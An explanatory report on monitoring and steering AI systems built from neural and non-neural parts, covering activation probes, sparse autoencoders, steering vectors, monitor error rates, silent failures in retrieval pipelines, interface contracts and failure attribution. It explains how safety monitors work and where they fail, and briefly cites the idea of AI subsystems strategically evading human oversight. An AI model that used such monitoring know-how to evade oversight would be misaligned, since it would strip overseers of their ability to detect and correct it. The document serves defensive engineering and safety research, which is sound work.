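# Monitoring and steering AI systems built from neural and non-neural parts

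## What is a heterogeneous AI system, and what does it mean to monitor or steer one?

A heterogeneous AI system is one in which some components are neural networks and others are not. A component is a part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a language model, a document search engine, a rule checker or a motor controller. An interface is where one component's output becomes another's input. Monitoring such a system means running a procedure that observes it in operation and raises a warning or triggers an action. Steering it means changing what it does, while it runs or between runs, without retraining its models from scratch.

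A related term is "compound AI system", which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined on the Berkeley AI Research blog in 2024 as a system that handles AI tasks with several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to a model, retrievers and external tools. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. The term overlaps with "heterogeneous AI system" but does not mean the same thing. Five chained calls to one language model make a compound system that is not heterogeneous, because its components are all of one kind. A robot with a vision network and a conventional controller is heterogeneous, but it has no language model. The formula is still useful here because it represents the design separately from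 the components, and a fault can lie in how the components are connected.

### Three examples

The most common heterogeneous system is probably a language model with a retriever and tools. Software first splits a collection of documents into chunks, and an embedding model (a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector) gives each chunk a vector. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a vector. The retriever then picks the few chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. The language model receives the question and those chunks and writes an answer. In many systems, the language model can also output a request for a tool, such as a calculator or a web search. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.

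The second example is a neural classifier that feeds a logic program. In software that decides whether a scanned invoice may be paid, the classifier labels the scan "signed" or "unsigned". The logic program takes that label as a fact and applies rules such as "no payment without a signature". If the label is wrong, the program reaches a wrong conclusion through valid steps. *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) presents a prototype with a related design for predicting heart disease. A filter rejects unsuitable inputs, three models (a logistic regression, a decision tree and a neural network) each make a prediction, an aggregator combines the predictions, and a rule guard can override the result. Zaharia and colleagues describe another example, the olympiad geometry system AlphaGeometry, in which a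 language model proposes constructions and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them.

The third is a robot. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs the positions of objects, and a conventional controller uses a fixed equation to compute motor commands from those positions. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists a more complex case, a simulated search-and-rescue drone in which a neural network detects objects, language models plan, and calls to a software interface adjust the flight path. A robot's output changes its next input, so an error such as a wrong turn can affect the camera images the system receives afterward.

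The first of these systems passes text between its parts, the second passes symbols, and the third passes measurements and commands. All three share an engineering difficulty. Within a single neural network, engineers can use calculus to compute how a small change in any internal number affects the final output, and many of the methods for training and diagnosing networks depend on this calculation. Zaharia and colleagues point out that search engines and code interpreters are not differentiable, so the calculation stops when it reaches one.

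### Where a monitor can look

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, sorts monitors by what they observe (a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal computation) and by type (filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors). For a heterogeneous system, it is more practical to sort monitors by the access they need.

Monitoring outputs and logs requires the least access. Anyone who operates the system can keep its answers and actions, and even a customer can keep the answers. Monitoring the interfaces between components requires more, because the monitor has to run in the code that joins them, and only whoever builds or hosts the system controls that code. This monitor produces a trace, the ordered record of what each component received and produced in one run, such as the search query, the chunks that came back, the tool call and the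 tool's reply. The third place to monitor is inside a neural block, in its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. This requires running the network oneself or having the cooperation of whoever runs it. A company that rents a language model from a provider normally receives text but no activations, while one that runs a model with published weights on its own machines can record all of them.

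The non-neural components have no activations, but they are often easier to inspect. A logic program can log every rule it applied, and a controller's equation can be read directly. The neural components are the opaque ones, which is why interpretability research has concentrated on them. Vanbrabant and colleagues object that explanations of single models leave the surrounding system opaque. Their argument is the subject of a later section.

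### Where engineers can intervene

Operators can steer a system at roughly the same points where they can monitor it. The easiest interventions are changes to prompts and routing, which include the instructions that a language model receives, the documents that the retriever may search, and the choice of which model or tool handles a request. These changes require control only of the code that joins the parts. The input filter in the heart-disease prototype is an example.

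An engineer can also change the activations inside a neural block while it runs, given write access in addition to the read access that an activation monitor needs.

Last, a supervisor outside the neural block, either a program or a person, can replace the block's output with a safe one, as the rule guard does in the prototype. The *Singapore Consensus* names the balance between efficiency and safety as the main difficulty with such overrides. For example, if a supervisor lands a search drone whenever there is any doubt, the drone stays safe but finds nobody. Runtime assurance, the engineering discipline that deals with checked supervisors of this kind, comes later in the report.

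### Activations, and the tools that read and change them

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines its entries using numbers fixed in training (the weights), and passes a new vector on. A language model does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, the vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream. The state h is this vector at one layer and one token. It often has thousands of entries, which together represent the text so far.

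A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from h. The simplest kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of learned weights with the same length as h, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number b shifts the result up or down, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.4, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.9, and p is about 0.71. To train the monitor, developers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and adjust w and b until p is high for the harmful requests and low for the harmless ones. The monitor then raises a warning when p exceeds a chosen threshold.

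A text has many tokens, so the probe must reduce many values to one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal when there are ten harmful tokens among ten thousand harmless ones, so one of the team's designs keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. The team estimates that its best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used by language-model classifiers with comparable accuracy. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

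A probe is specific to the network whose activations it was trained on. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes the usual practice as training one probe for each combination of model, task and numerical precision, and reports that small numerical differences at serving time do not harm probes that read the prompt. Changes in the data are a bigger problem. Kramár and colleagues, for example, found that probes trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a probe detects a correlation, so it can succeed on activations that have no causal role in the model's output.

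Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. Its motive is the hypothesis of superposition, according to which a network represents more features than h has entries, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), it computes

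z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ of h from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and the amount of activity in z. Each entry of z stands for one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. People or language models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

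The reconstruction is never exact, and Sharkey and colleagues list the size of the error as one of the method's main weaknesses. They also note that the features depend on the training data. In one earlier experiment, SAEs trained on general web-style text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. An SAE used in a different setting from the one it was trained for may therefore lack features that matter there.

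Steering vectors change activations instead of reading them:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is a direction that pushes behaviour one way, and α sets how strongly. Engineers often compute v from two groups of examples, such as answers that flatter the user and answers that do not, by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They then add αv at one layer, usually at every new token, and the remaining layers process the altered state. The weights do not change, so engineers can restore the original model by no longer adding αv.

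The formula is simple, but the same v acts on a different h each time. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect on the output depends on h and on how later layers process it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed on others or pushed behaviour in the opposite direction.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

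A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of bad cases it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. Which error matters more depends on the use, and above all on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Kramár and colleagues, who had to separate attacks from the far more common requests of programmers and defenders, gave the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic when they set their thresholds.

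They also used two thresholds instead of one. The probe alone classified cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model classified the rest. When about 8% of cases went to the language model, the two together had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but an operator cannot use it alone to predict the number of false alarms. A monitor with a high AUROC may still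 be useless if the operator can tolerate only one false alarm in ten thousand.

### The arithmetic of composition

Suppose a system has six components, each right 98% of the time, and its result is right only if all six are. If their errors are independent, the result is right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). With twenty components, this drops to 67%.

Component errors are rarely independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of language-model agents that work out value-added tax, uses the product of the components' accuracies as a baseline and explains why real systems do better or worse. When errors cluster on the same hard cases, the system does better than the baseline. If all six components always failed together, it would be right 98% of the time. When errors fall on different cases, the system does worse, though only slightly. If no two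 components ever failed on the same case, it would be right 88% of the time.

So dependence alone cannot push the system below 88% if every component stays at 98%. Larger losses occur when components fall below that level. Teams usually measure a component on clean inputs, but inside the system it receives the previous component's output, which may contain errors. In the tax example, misclassifying the sale can bias the jurisdiction, rate and exemption that follow. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports that most of the failures its pipelines did not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. The planner's reliability also varied. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, introduced errors in about 29% of cases on one reasoning benchmark and 40% on another.

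The product also assumes that nothing repairs a mistake. A checker can, which is a good reason to use a symbolic engine to check a language model's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer, so a second language model is a weaker check than its own accuracy suggests.

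A system with more components can therefore fail in more ways, but it also has more interfaces where people can monitor it. The *Singapore Consensus* gives two reasons why modular systems could be easier to oversee. Subsystems with narrow tasks and no direct knowledge of each other have less opportunity to evade human oversight strategically, and people can more easily monitor the information that passes between them. It adds that, when it was written, there was only limited empirical work on how controllable different modular systems and monitoring arrangements are. The first reason also applies only if the subsystems have no direct knowledge of each other, and many current designs do not meet that condition. Zhu and colleagues list persistent memory with shared contexts among the standard modules of agentic systems, in which several language-model agents work together, and agents that share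 a memory have some knowledge of each other.

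## Why can a system fail while every component looks healthy?

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, describes a system made of a retriever and a language model that gave worse answers than usual for eleven days before anyone noticed. Its F1 score had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of returned results that are correct, with recall, the share of correct results that are returned. The retriever still returned documents, the language model still wrote fluent text, and every health check passed. A rebuild of the search index had caused the problem by changing how the software normalised the documents' embedding vectors. After the rebuild, 40% of the documents the retriever picked were irrelevant, and the language model still used them to write its answers.

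An invented example with very short vectors shows how this can happen. Let the query be q = (1, 0) and the documents A = (0.9, 0.1) and B = (3, 3). Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q| |d|)

Here |d| is the length of d. The cosine is 0.99 for A and 0.71 for B, so the retriever picks A. The dot product q·d is 0.9 for A and 3 for B, so it would rank B first, because B is long even though it points 45 degrees away from the query. To save time, many search systems skip the division and instead rescale every document vector to length 1 when they build the index. The dot product then ranks documents exactly as the cosine would. If a rebuild leaves out the rescaling, the same search code puts B first. It still performs the same multiplications and additions, so latency does not change and the program raises no error.

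Paul and Nandy call the scores in their case cosine similarities, which is puzzling because a cosine does not depend on vector length. Perhaps the system computed dot products on vectors it assumed had length 1, as in the example. The rebuild may also have changed something other than length, such as an average that the software subtracts from every vector. The paper does not give enough detail to determine what happened.

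In either case, the health checks measured latency, error rate and uptime, and all three were normal. The retriever returned the highest-scoring documents, and the language model wrote an answer from them. The search code depended on a property that the index no longer had, and no program checked for it.

In a second incident in the paper, a scheduled job rebuilt an index with a newer OpenAI embedding model, while users' queries still went through the older one. Both models produce vectors of 1,536 numbers, so the mismatch caused no error. But two separately trained models give the same text vectors that point in different directions, so the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever kept returning its usual number of documents for nine days, until a user complained.

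The problem also occurs outside search. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when each controller works as designed, and that a deployed system's predictions can change the data it later receives.

### The study of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports. Ninety-seven came from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of twelve open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for joining language models to other software. The other 53 came from companies' production systems. They included an incident if the system had at least two interacting AI components, someone had documented the root cause, and the problem affected users or triggered an alert to an on-call engineer.

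Two researchers labelled every incident and sorted the labels into 23 failure modes in five categories. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, generation for 31, tools for 29, orchestration (the code that decides which component runs next) for 28, and integration (mismatched data formats between components) for 24. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

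To test remedies, the researchers built a system with six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the retrieved documents, a language model, a tool runner and an orchestrator. They broke it on purpose in 23 ways, one for each failure mode. In one scenario they swapped the embedding model without notice, and in another they added 200 milliseconds of delay. They ran each scenario 100 times with each remedy and 100 times without it.

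| Remedy | How it works | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Checks the type of each field that crosses an interface | Fall in integration failures | 92% |
| Circuit breakers | Cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and sends a fallback reply | Fall in the number of components a fault reaches (from 3.8 to 0.4) | 89% |
| Semantic validators | Checks whether a well-formed output makes sense | Share of such errors caught | 81% |
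| Quality gates | Scores what passes between components against a threshold | Share of silent degradation caught | 73% |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits | Fall in the share of concurrent requests affected (from 78% to 28%) | 64% |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Typed interfaces have the highest figure, but it applies only to integration failures, which were 16% of the incidents. A type checker would not have detected the problem with the rebuilt index, because the vectors were still lists of numbers. The paper also gives no false-alarm rates for the gates and validators.

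Test systems with three or more remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy concede that this is a weak baseline, since many teams already retry failed calls with increasing waits. The remedies also added delay, with a median of 120 milliseconds per request for quality gates and 5 to 15 milliseconds at each interface for type checks.

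The sample contains only failures that somebody noticed and explained, so it cannot show how many silent failures go unnoticed, and the average of 4.2 days leaves out any that are still running. The company incidents came from a small number of organisations, and the open-source ones came disproportionately from LangChain and LlamaIndex, so the percentages may not hold for deployed systems in general. The two researchers' labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

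In their workshop slides, Paul and Nandy go further and conclude that compound systems fail at the boundaries between components, not within them. The study's method partly assumes this conclusion, because the researchers recorded a "failing component boundary" for every incident. Some of their failure modes, such as a change in the format of a language model's output, can begin inside a single component.

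The same team defined the failure modes, wrote one fault for each, and chose the remedies, so the experiment was not independent of the taxonomy. The confidence intervals reflect repeated runs of one test system and do not measure how much results would vary between systems.

A few details are also wrong or inconsistent. In one reported incident, a strict equality check failed after a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programming languages. But both numerals represent the same number in standard 64-bit arithmetic, so the check would have passed. The paper also states that no single remedy addresses more than 40% of failure modes, while the slides give 40% as the largest cut in recovery time from a single remedy. Readers can verify the mechanism behind the opening case by hand, but the effectiveness figures are better read only as signs that the remedies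 can work.

### How other catalogues compare

The best-known earlier catalogue is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues built for teams of language-model agents in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They derived 14 failure modes from 150 runs of benchmark tasks, then used a language model to label most of a larger set of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as an agent that disobeys its task specification; misalignment between agents, such as one that ignores another's input; and failures to verify the result. The runs used older models, so the frequency of each mode is mostly of historical interest.

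MAST has no category for stale indexes or mismatched data types because it is based on conversations between agents. It covers how agents misunderstand a task or each other when all the software works, a problem Paul and Nandy treat only briefly.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied bugs in 40 open-source projects. They gathered 13,602 issues and code changes and examined a sample of 385 by hand. The most common root causes were data schema mismatches (28.0%), in which one part of a system produces data in a form that another does not accept, and dependency drift (21.9%), in which an outside software library changes. In one example, the Haystack toolkit crashed because a method returned nothing when the next piece of code needed a pair of values.

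Most symptoms in this sample were visible errors. Anomalies in an agent's behaviour made up only 6.8%, compared with 51% for silent failures in the incident study. Much of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked, since developers are more likely to file bug reports about crashes than about plausible wrong answers. Most of the 145 practitioners Shah and colleagues surveyed found the catalogue representative, but some asked for better coverage of semantic failures and coordination between agents. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs with wrong results often finished without any hard error signal, which supports the idea that silent failures are common.

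The architecture also affects which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their own private memory instead of sharing a workspace. Three MAST modes, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise in such systems. These systems also have failures that MAST does not list, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover. A team that uses any of these catalogues as a checklist should first confirm that its own system resembles the ones sampled for that catalogue.

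### Recording what crosses an interface

Software has to record what passes through an interface before it can check that interface. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named attributes. Spans can contain other spans, so a single user request produces a tree of spans, called a trace.

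For each call to a language model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require a record of the operation type and the provider's name, as well as the error type if the call fails and the requested model's name if it is available. They recommend also recording the name of the model that answered, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, and the conventions warn that this text is likely to contain sensitive information.

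A trace with only the default fields would have looked normal throughout the eleven-day failure, because it shows that a model call took place but not what the retriever had put in the prompt. The same trace could have helped in the nine-day case if the team had recorded both the re-indexing job and the users' queries, because the two sets of embedding calls would have had different model names.

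OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now only points to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release. They already cover retrieval, memory operations, planning and tool calls. They also define a standard record for an evaluator's score, but another program has to compute the score. Greptime (2026), another vendor, judged in May that the core concepts had settled, though field names might still change.

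Teams can use the conventions now if they keep to one version and test for changes. They also need to record each component where it runs. Wang notes that a gateway, a proxy that model calls pass through, does not capture retrieval or tools that run inside the application. Traces also help with diagnosis, the subject of the next section.

### Checking types, units and ranges

The simplest check compares each message with a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. This catches a missing value or a word where the next component requires a number, but not a wrong unit. If a vision network reports a distance of 12 feet as "12", a controller designed for metres will treat it as 12 metres. A similar error occurs when the network gives a position relative to the camera and the controller treats it as relative to the vehicle. Designers can prevent these errors by sending the unit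 and frame of reference with the number, so that a program can compare them with what the controller requires.

Engineers can turn some hidden assumptions into range checks. If the search code needs vectors of length 1, the indexing job can compute each vector's length and stop when one differs from 1 by more than a rounding error. In the invented example, document B's vector has a length of about 4.24, so the job would stop before any user saw a bad answer. The check takes very little compute, but somebody has to know about the assumption to write it.

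### Detecting drift in scores

When nobody has identified the assumption, a monitor can still look for changes in the numbers that cross the interface. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to do this. An engineer saves a reference sample of retrieval scores from a period when the system worked well, and the monitor compares recent scores with it. For any score s, let F_ref(s) be the share of reference scores at or below s, and F_now(s) the same share for recent scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

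D = max over s of |F_ref(s) − F_now(s)|

Suppose 30% of the reference scores and 55% of the recent ones are at or below 0.75. If no other score gives a larger gap, D is 0.25. For two samples of n scores each, chance alone pushes D above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) in about 5% of tests. With 500 scores in each sample, that limit is 0.086. D is above it, so the monitor raises a warning.

The nine-day failure would have been easy to detect this way. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between two averages cannot exceed D, so a fall in the average from 0.78 to 0.41 means D is at least 0.37.

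The test assumes that the scores in a sample are independent, but scores for documents retrieved by the same query are not, so it is safer to use one score per query. A monitor run daily at the 5% level will also raise a false alarm about once every twenty days. With 100,000 scores in each sample, the limit drops to 0.006 and the test flags changes too small to matter, so operators of busy systems also need to set a minimum D.

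The distribution of retrieval scores may drift after a product launch because users ask new questions, even though the retriever still works. The distribution can also stay the same when an answer is wrong, because an outdated document can match a query as closely as a current one.

Paul and Nandy's quality gate uses a simpler rule, blocking a request when the average similarity of its documents falls below 0.62. The gate can act on a single request, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a batch. However, embedding models produce different typical similarity scores, so engineers must recalibrate the threshold whenever they change the model.

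### Checking meaning

A semantic validator checks whether an output makes sense. For a tool, it may check that a returned temperature is physically possible. For a language model, it may check that the answer addresses the question or that the retrieved documents support the answer.

In the eleven-day case, a validator that compared answers with the retrieved documents could have passed most answers, because the language model had used the documents it was given. But those documents were wrong, and only a check that compared them with the query, or the final answer with an independent source, could have exposed the problem.

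Many semantic validators are language models, which raises the problem of shared mistakes from the previous section. A fixed set of test questions avoids this problem. People mark the correct documents for each question once, and software runs the questions after every rebuild. In the invented example, A is marked correct for the test question (1, 0), so the test fails if the retriever returns B. The set covers only the kinds of question it contains, so teams have to update it as users' questions change.

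### Allowing a component to answer "unknown"

A retriever that always returns its five best matches gives the next component no sign when all five are poor. The same is true of a classifier that must label every scan "signed" or "unsigned", even a black one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural components should report an "unknown" or degraded status when their inputs break an assumption or their uncertainty is too high.

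Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 invoices. If it returns "unknown" for the 100 invoices where its confidence is lowest, and 15 of the errors are among them, 5 errors remain and staff have 100 invoices to check by hand. The benefit depends on whether confidence is lower when the label is wrong. If confidence is unrelated to errors, withholding a tenth of the labels removes only about a tenth of the errors.

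The next component also has to handle the new value correctly. Many logic programs treat a fact they cannot prove as false. If the classifier returns "unknown", the program has no fact that the invoice is signed, so a rule such as "reject if not signed" rejects the invoice, as if the classifier had found no signature. The rules need a separate case for "unknown", such as sending the invoice to a person. Zheng and colleagues propose the principle as part of a research agenda and do not test it.

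### The fields of an interface contract

An interface contract collects these checks in one place. It lists the conditions a component's inputs must meet and the guarantees on its outputs. The table shows an example for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The fields follow Zheng and colleagues, but the values and the third column are illustrative.

| Field | Example | What software can check while the system runs |
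|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, unknown | Whether the label is on the list |
| Coordinates and units | Metres, relative to the vehicle | Whether the declared unit and frame match |
| Time | Time of the image; valid for 200 milliseconds | Whether the detection is too old |
| Uncertainty | A probability for each label | Whether a probability is present, but not whether it is accurate |
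| Provenance | Camera and model version | Whether the version is an approved one |
| Input assumptions | Daylight, clean lens, ten images a second | Image rate directly; light and lens only by estimate |
| Output promises | A reply within 50 milliseconds; position error under half a metre in 95% of cases | Reply time directly; position error only with reference measurements |
| Unknown or degraded status | Return "unknown" when an assumption fails | Whether the next component received and handled the status |

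Contracts are harder to enforce for neural components than for ordinary software, as the uncertainty field shows. A program can confirm that the detector attached a probability of 0.8, but a single detection can't show whether 0.8 is accurate. To check that, engineers need many detections that were given a probability of about 0.8 and whose correct answers are known. About 80% of those detections should be right. This match between stated probability and actual accuracy is called calibration, and it can deteriorate when the data change.

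*Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler's plan for a doctoral dissertation, uses the contract to separate properties that software can check directly at runtime from those it can't. Software can directly check timestamps and explicit policy rules. Calibration, agreement about what labels mean, and the match between training data and current data require statistical tests or offline validation. A contract that listed all of these as runtime checks would promise more than the monitor can check.

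Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could draft contracts from written requirements, but insist that other tools or people check the drafts. A later section discusses whether contracts for the parts together provide a guarantee for the whole system.

### What the 2026 proposals add

Ordinary interface schemas already describe fields and types. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose a more demanding kind of connector, the "symbolic seam", for places where a learned component passes its output to another part of the system. They define it as a function:

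φ: T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

T_in and T_out are the types of data that enter and leave the seam, and C⁽ᵛ⁾ is version v of a bundle of constraints. In the invoice system, the classifier might send the label "signed" with a confidence of 0.84. If version 7 of the constraints requires at least 0.9, the seam withholds the label from the logic program, reports a violation as the status, and records version 7 and the confidence in the trace. When the accounts department changes the rule, engineers issue version 8 and retest the seam, but they do not need to retrain the classifier.

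The proposal extends an ordinary schema so that types can include statistical properties, such as limits on calibration error, and versions show which rules were in force for any past decision. Schuler and colleagues also argue that a seam limits how far a change's effects can spread, so that replacing one component requires new tests only for that component and its neighbouring contracts.

This last claim is the least certain. A new classifier can use the same labels and satisfy the same schema as the old one but make mistakes on different invoices. If the old one failed mostly on small invoices and the new one fails on large ones, the cost of errors rises although the schema is unchanged. Schuler acknowledges in the dissertation plan that such hidden changes may require statistical evidence and broader validation.

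None of these proposals comes with experimental results. *Beyond Monolithic Models* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical company assistant, and seamKIT, the prototype in the dissertation plan, has not been implemented. Schuler plans to test it on a simulated perception system and a language-model assistant, measuring how many contract violations the monitors catch, how much delay they add compared with ordinary schemas, and how many faults go undetected when engineers retest only the parts that the contracts identify. The closest existing result is the 92% fall in integration failures that Paul and Nandy measured for typed interfaces. That result does not cover calibration, versioned rules or retesting.

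How many seams a system should have is also an open question. Too few leave important assumptions unwritten, but each one takes work to specify and maintain and slows the system down. Schuler proposes using them only at interfaces where safety or policy is at stake, where rules change often, or where engineers expect to replace a component.

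## How is the component responsible for a failure found?

Failure attribution uses the trace of a failed run to identify the component and the step responsible. Most research on it concerns teams of language-model agents, where a step is one agent's message or action. In this research, "agent" can also mean a part such as a planner or a tool runner, so it means roughly the same as "component".

Researchers test an attribution method on failed runs in which the responsible agent and step are already labelled. Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the method names the labelled agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the labelled step. Suppose the label for a ten-step run is "search agent, step 6", and the search agent also took step 3. The answer "search agent, step 3" is right at the agent level but wrong at the step level. Agent-level accuracy is usually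 higher because a run has fewer agents than steps, so a guess is more likely to be right.

### The correct answer depends on a convention

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task's first benchmark, Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

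Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

A run can contain several decisive mistakes, and Who&When's definition picks the earliest.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake, the run can still recover after it. The benchmark therefore labels the step where the system misses its chance to recover, which may be a verifier's step.

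To illustrate the difference, suppose a system has to calculate the delivery charge for a 5 kg parcel at €2 per kilogram.

| Step | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the weight, the price and a check |
| 2 | Search agent | Reports 12 kg, the weight of a larger model on the same web page |
| 3 | Calculator | Computes 12 × 2 = 24 |
| 4 | Verifier, instructed to compare every figure with its source | Approves the result |
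| 5 | Writer | Answers "€24" (the correct charge is €10) |

Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would save the run, since a rejection at step 4 would send the system back to the web page. Both mistakes are therefore decisive. Who&When's definition selects step 2 because it came first, while TraceElephant's rule selects step 4. A method that answers "search agent, step 2" is right on both measures under Who&When's convention and wrong on both under TraceElephant's. If the verifier's only job had been to check the arithmetic, both conventions would select step 2. Neither selects the calculator, although its output is the first wrong price in the trace.

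The two labels also suggest different repairs, one to the search agent and one to the verifier, and an engineer may well want to make both.

The labels in Who&When do not always follow its formal definition. The annotators' instructions were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one of that agent's steps. In the parcel example, an annotator who thought the careless approval was worse than the misreading could have chosen the verifier.

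In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. They also raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% on one part of the benchmark by numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance to the prompt. Some of the scores in early work were therefore low because the prompt did not explain the convention well.

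Other researchers reject the idea of a single answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 runs, and the experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Their benchmark keeps all the labels and ranks steps by how many experts chose them. They conclude that language models had seemed poor at attribution mainly because benchmarks accepted only one answer. That may be partly right, but it is also easier to match one of several accepted answers, especially when a model answers several times. Shapley-value attribution, which a later section covers, divides responsibility among components instead of choosing one. *DCFA* (2026) still uses a single answer, the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure.

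### Three ways to search a trace

The usual attribution method is to give the trace to a language model, called the judge, and ask it which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of this method.

All-at-once attribution gives the judge the whole trace in one prompt. Step-by-step attribution gives it the first step, then the first two, and so on, and stops when the judge reports an error in the newest step. In binary search, the judge chooses which half of the trace contains the decisive mistake, and the search repeats on that half until one step is left.

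The methods differ considerably in how many tokens they process. For a trace of 32 steps with 500 tokens each, all-at-once processes 16,000 tokens. Binary search needs five rounds and processes about 31,000. Step-by-step processes the earlier steps again at every step, so if it stops at step 20, it has processed 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 tokens. These figures leave out the instructions, which the last two methods also repeat.

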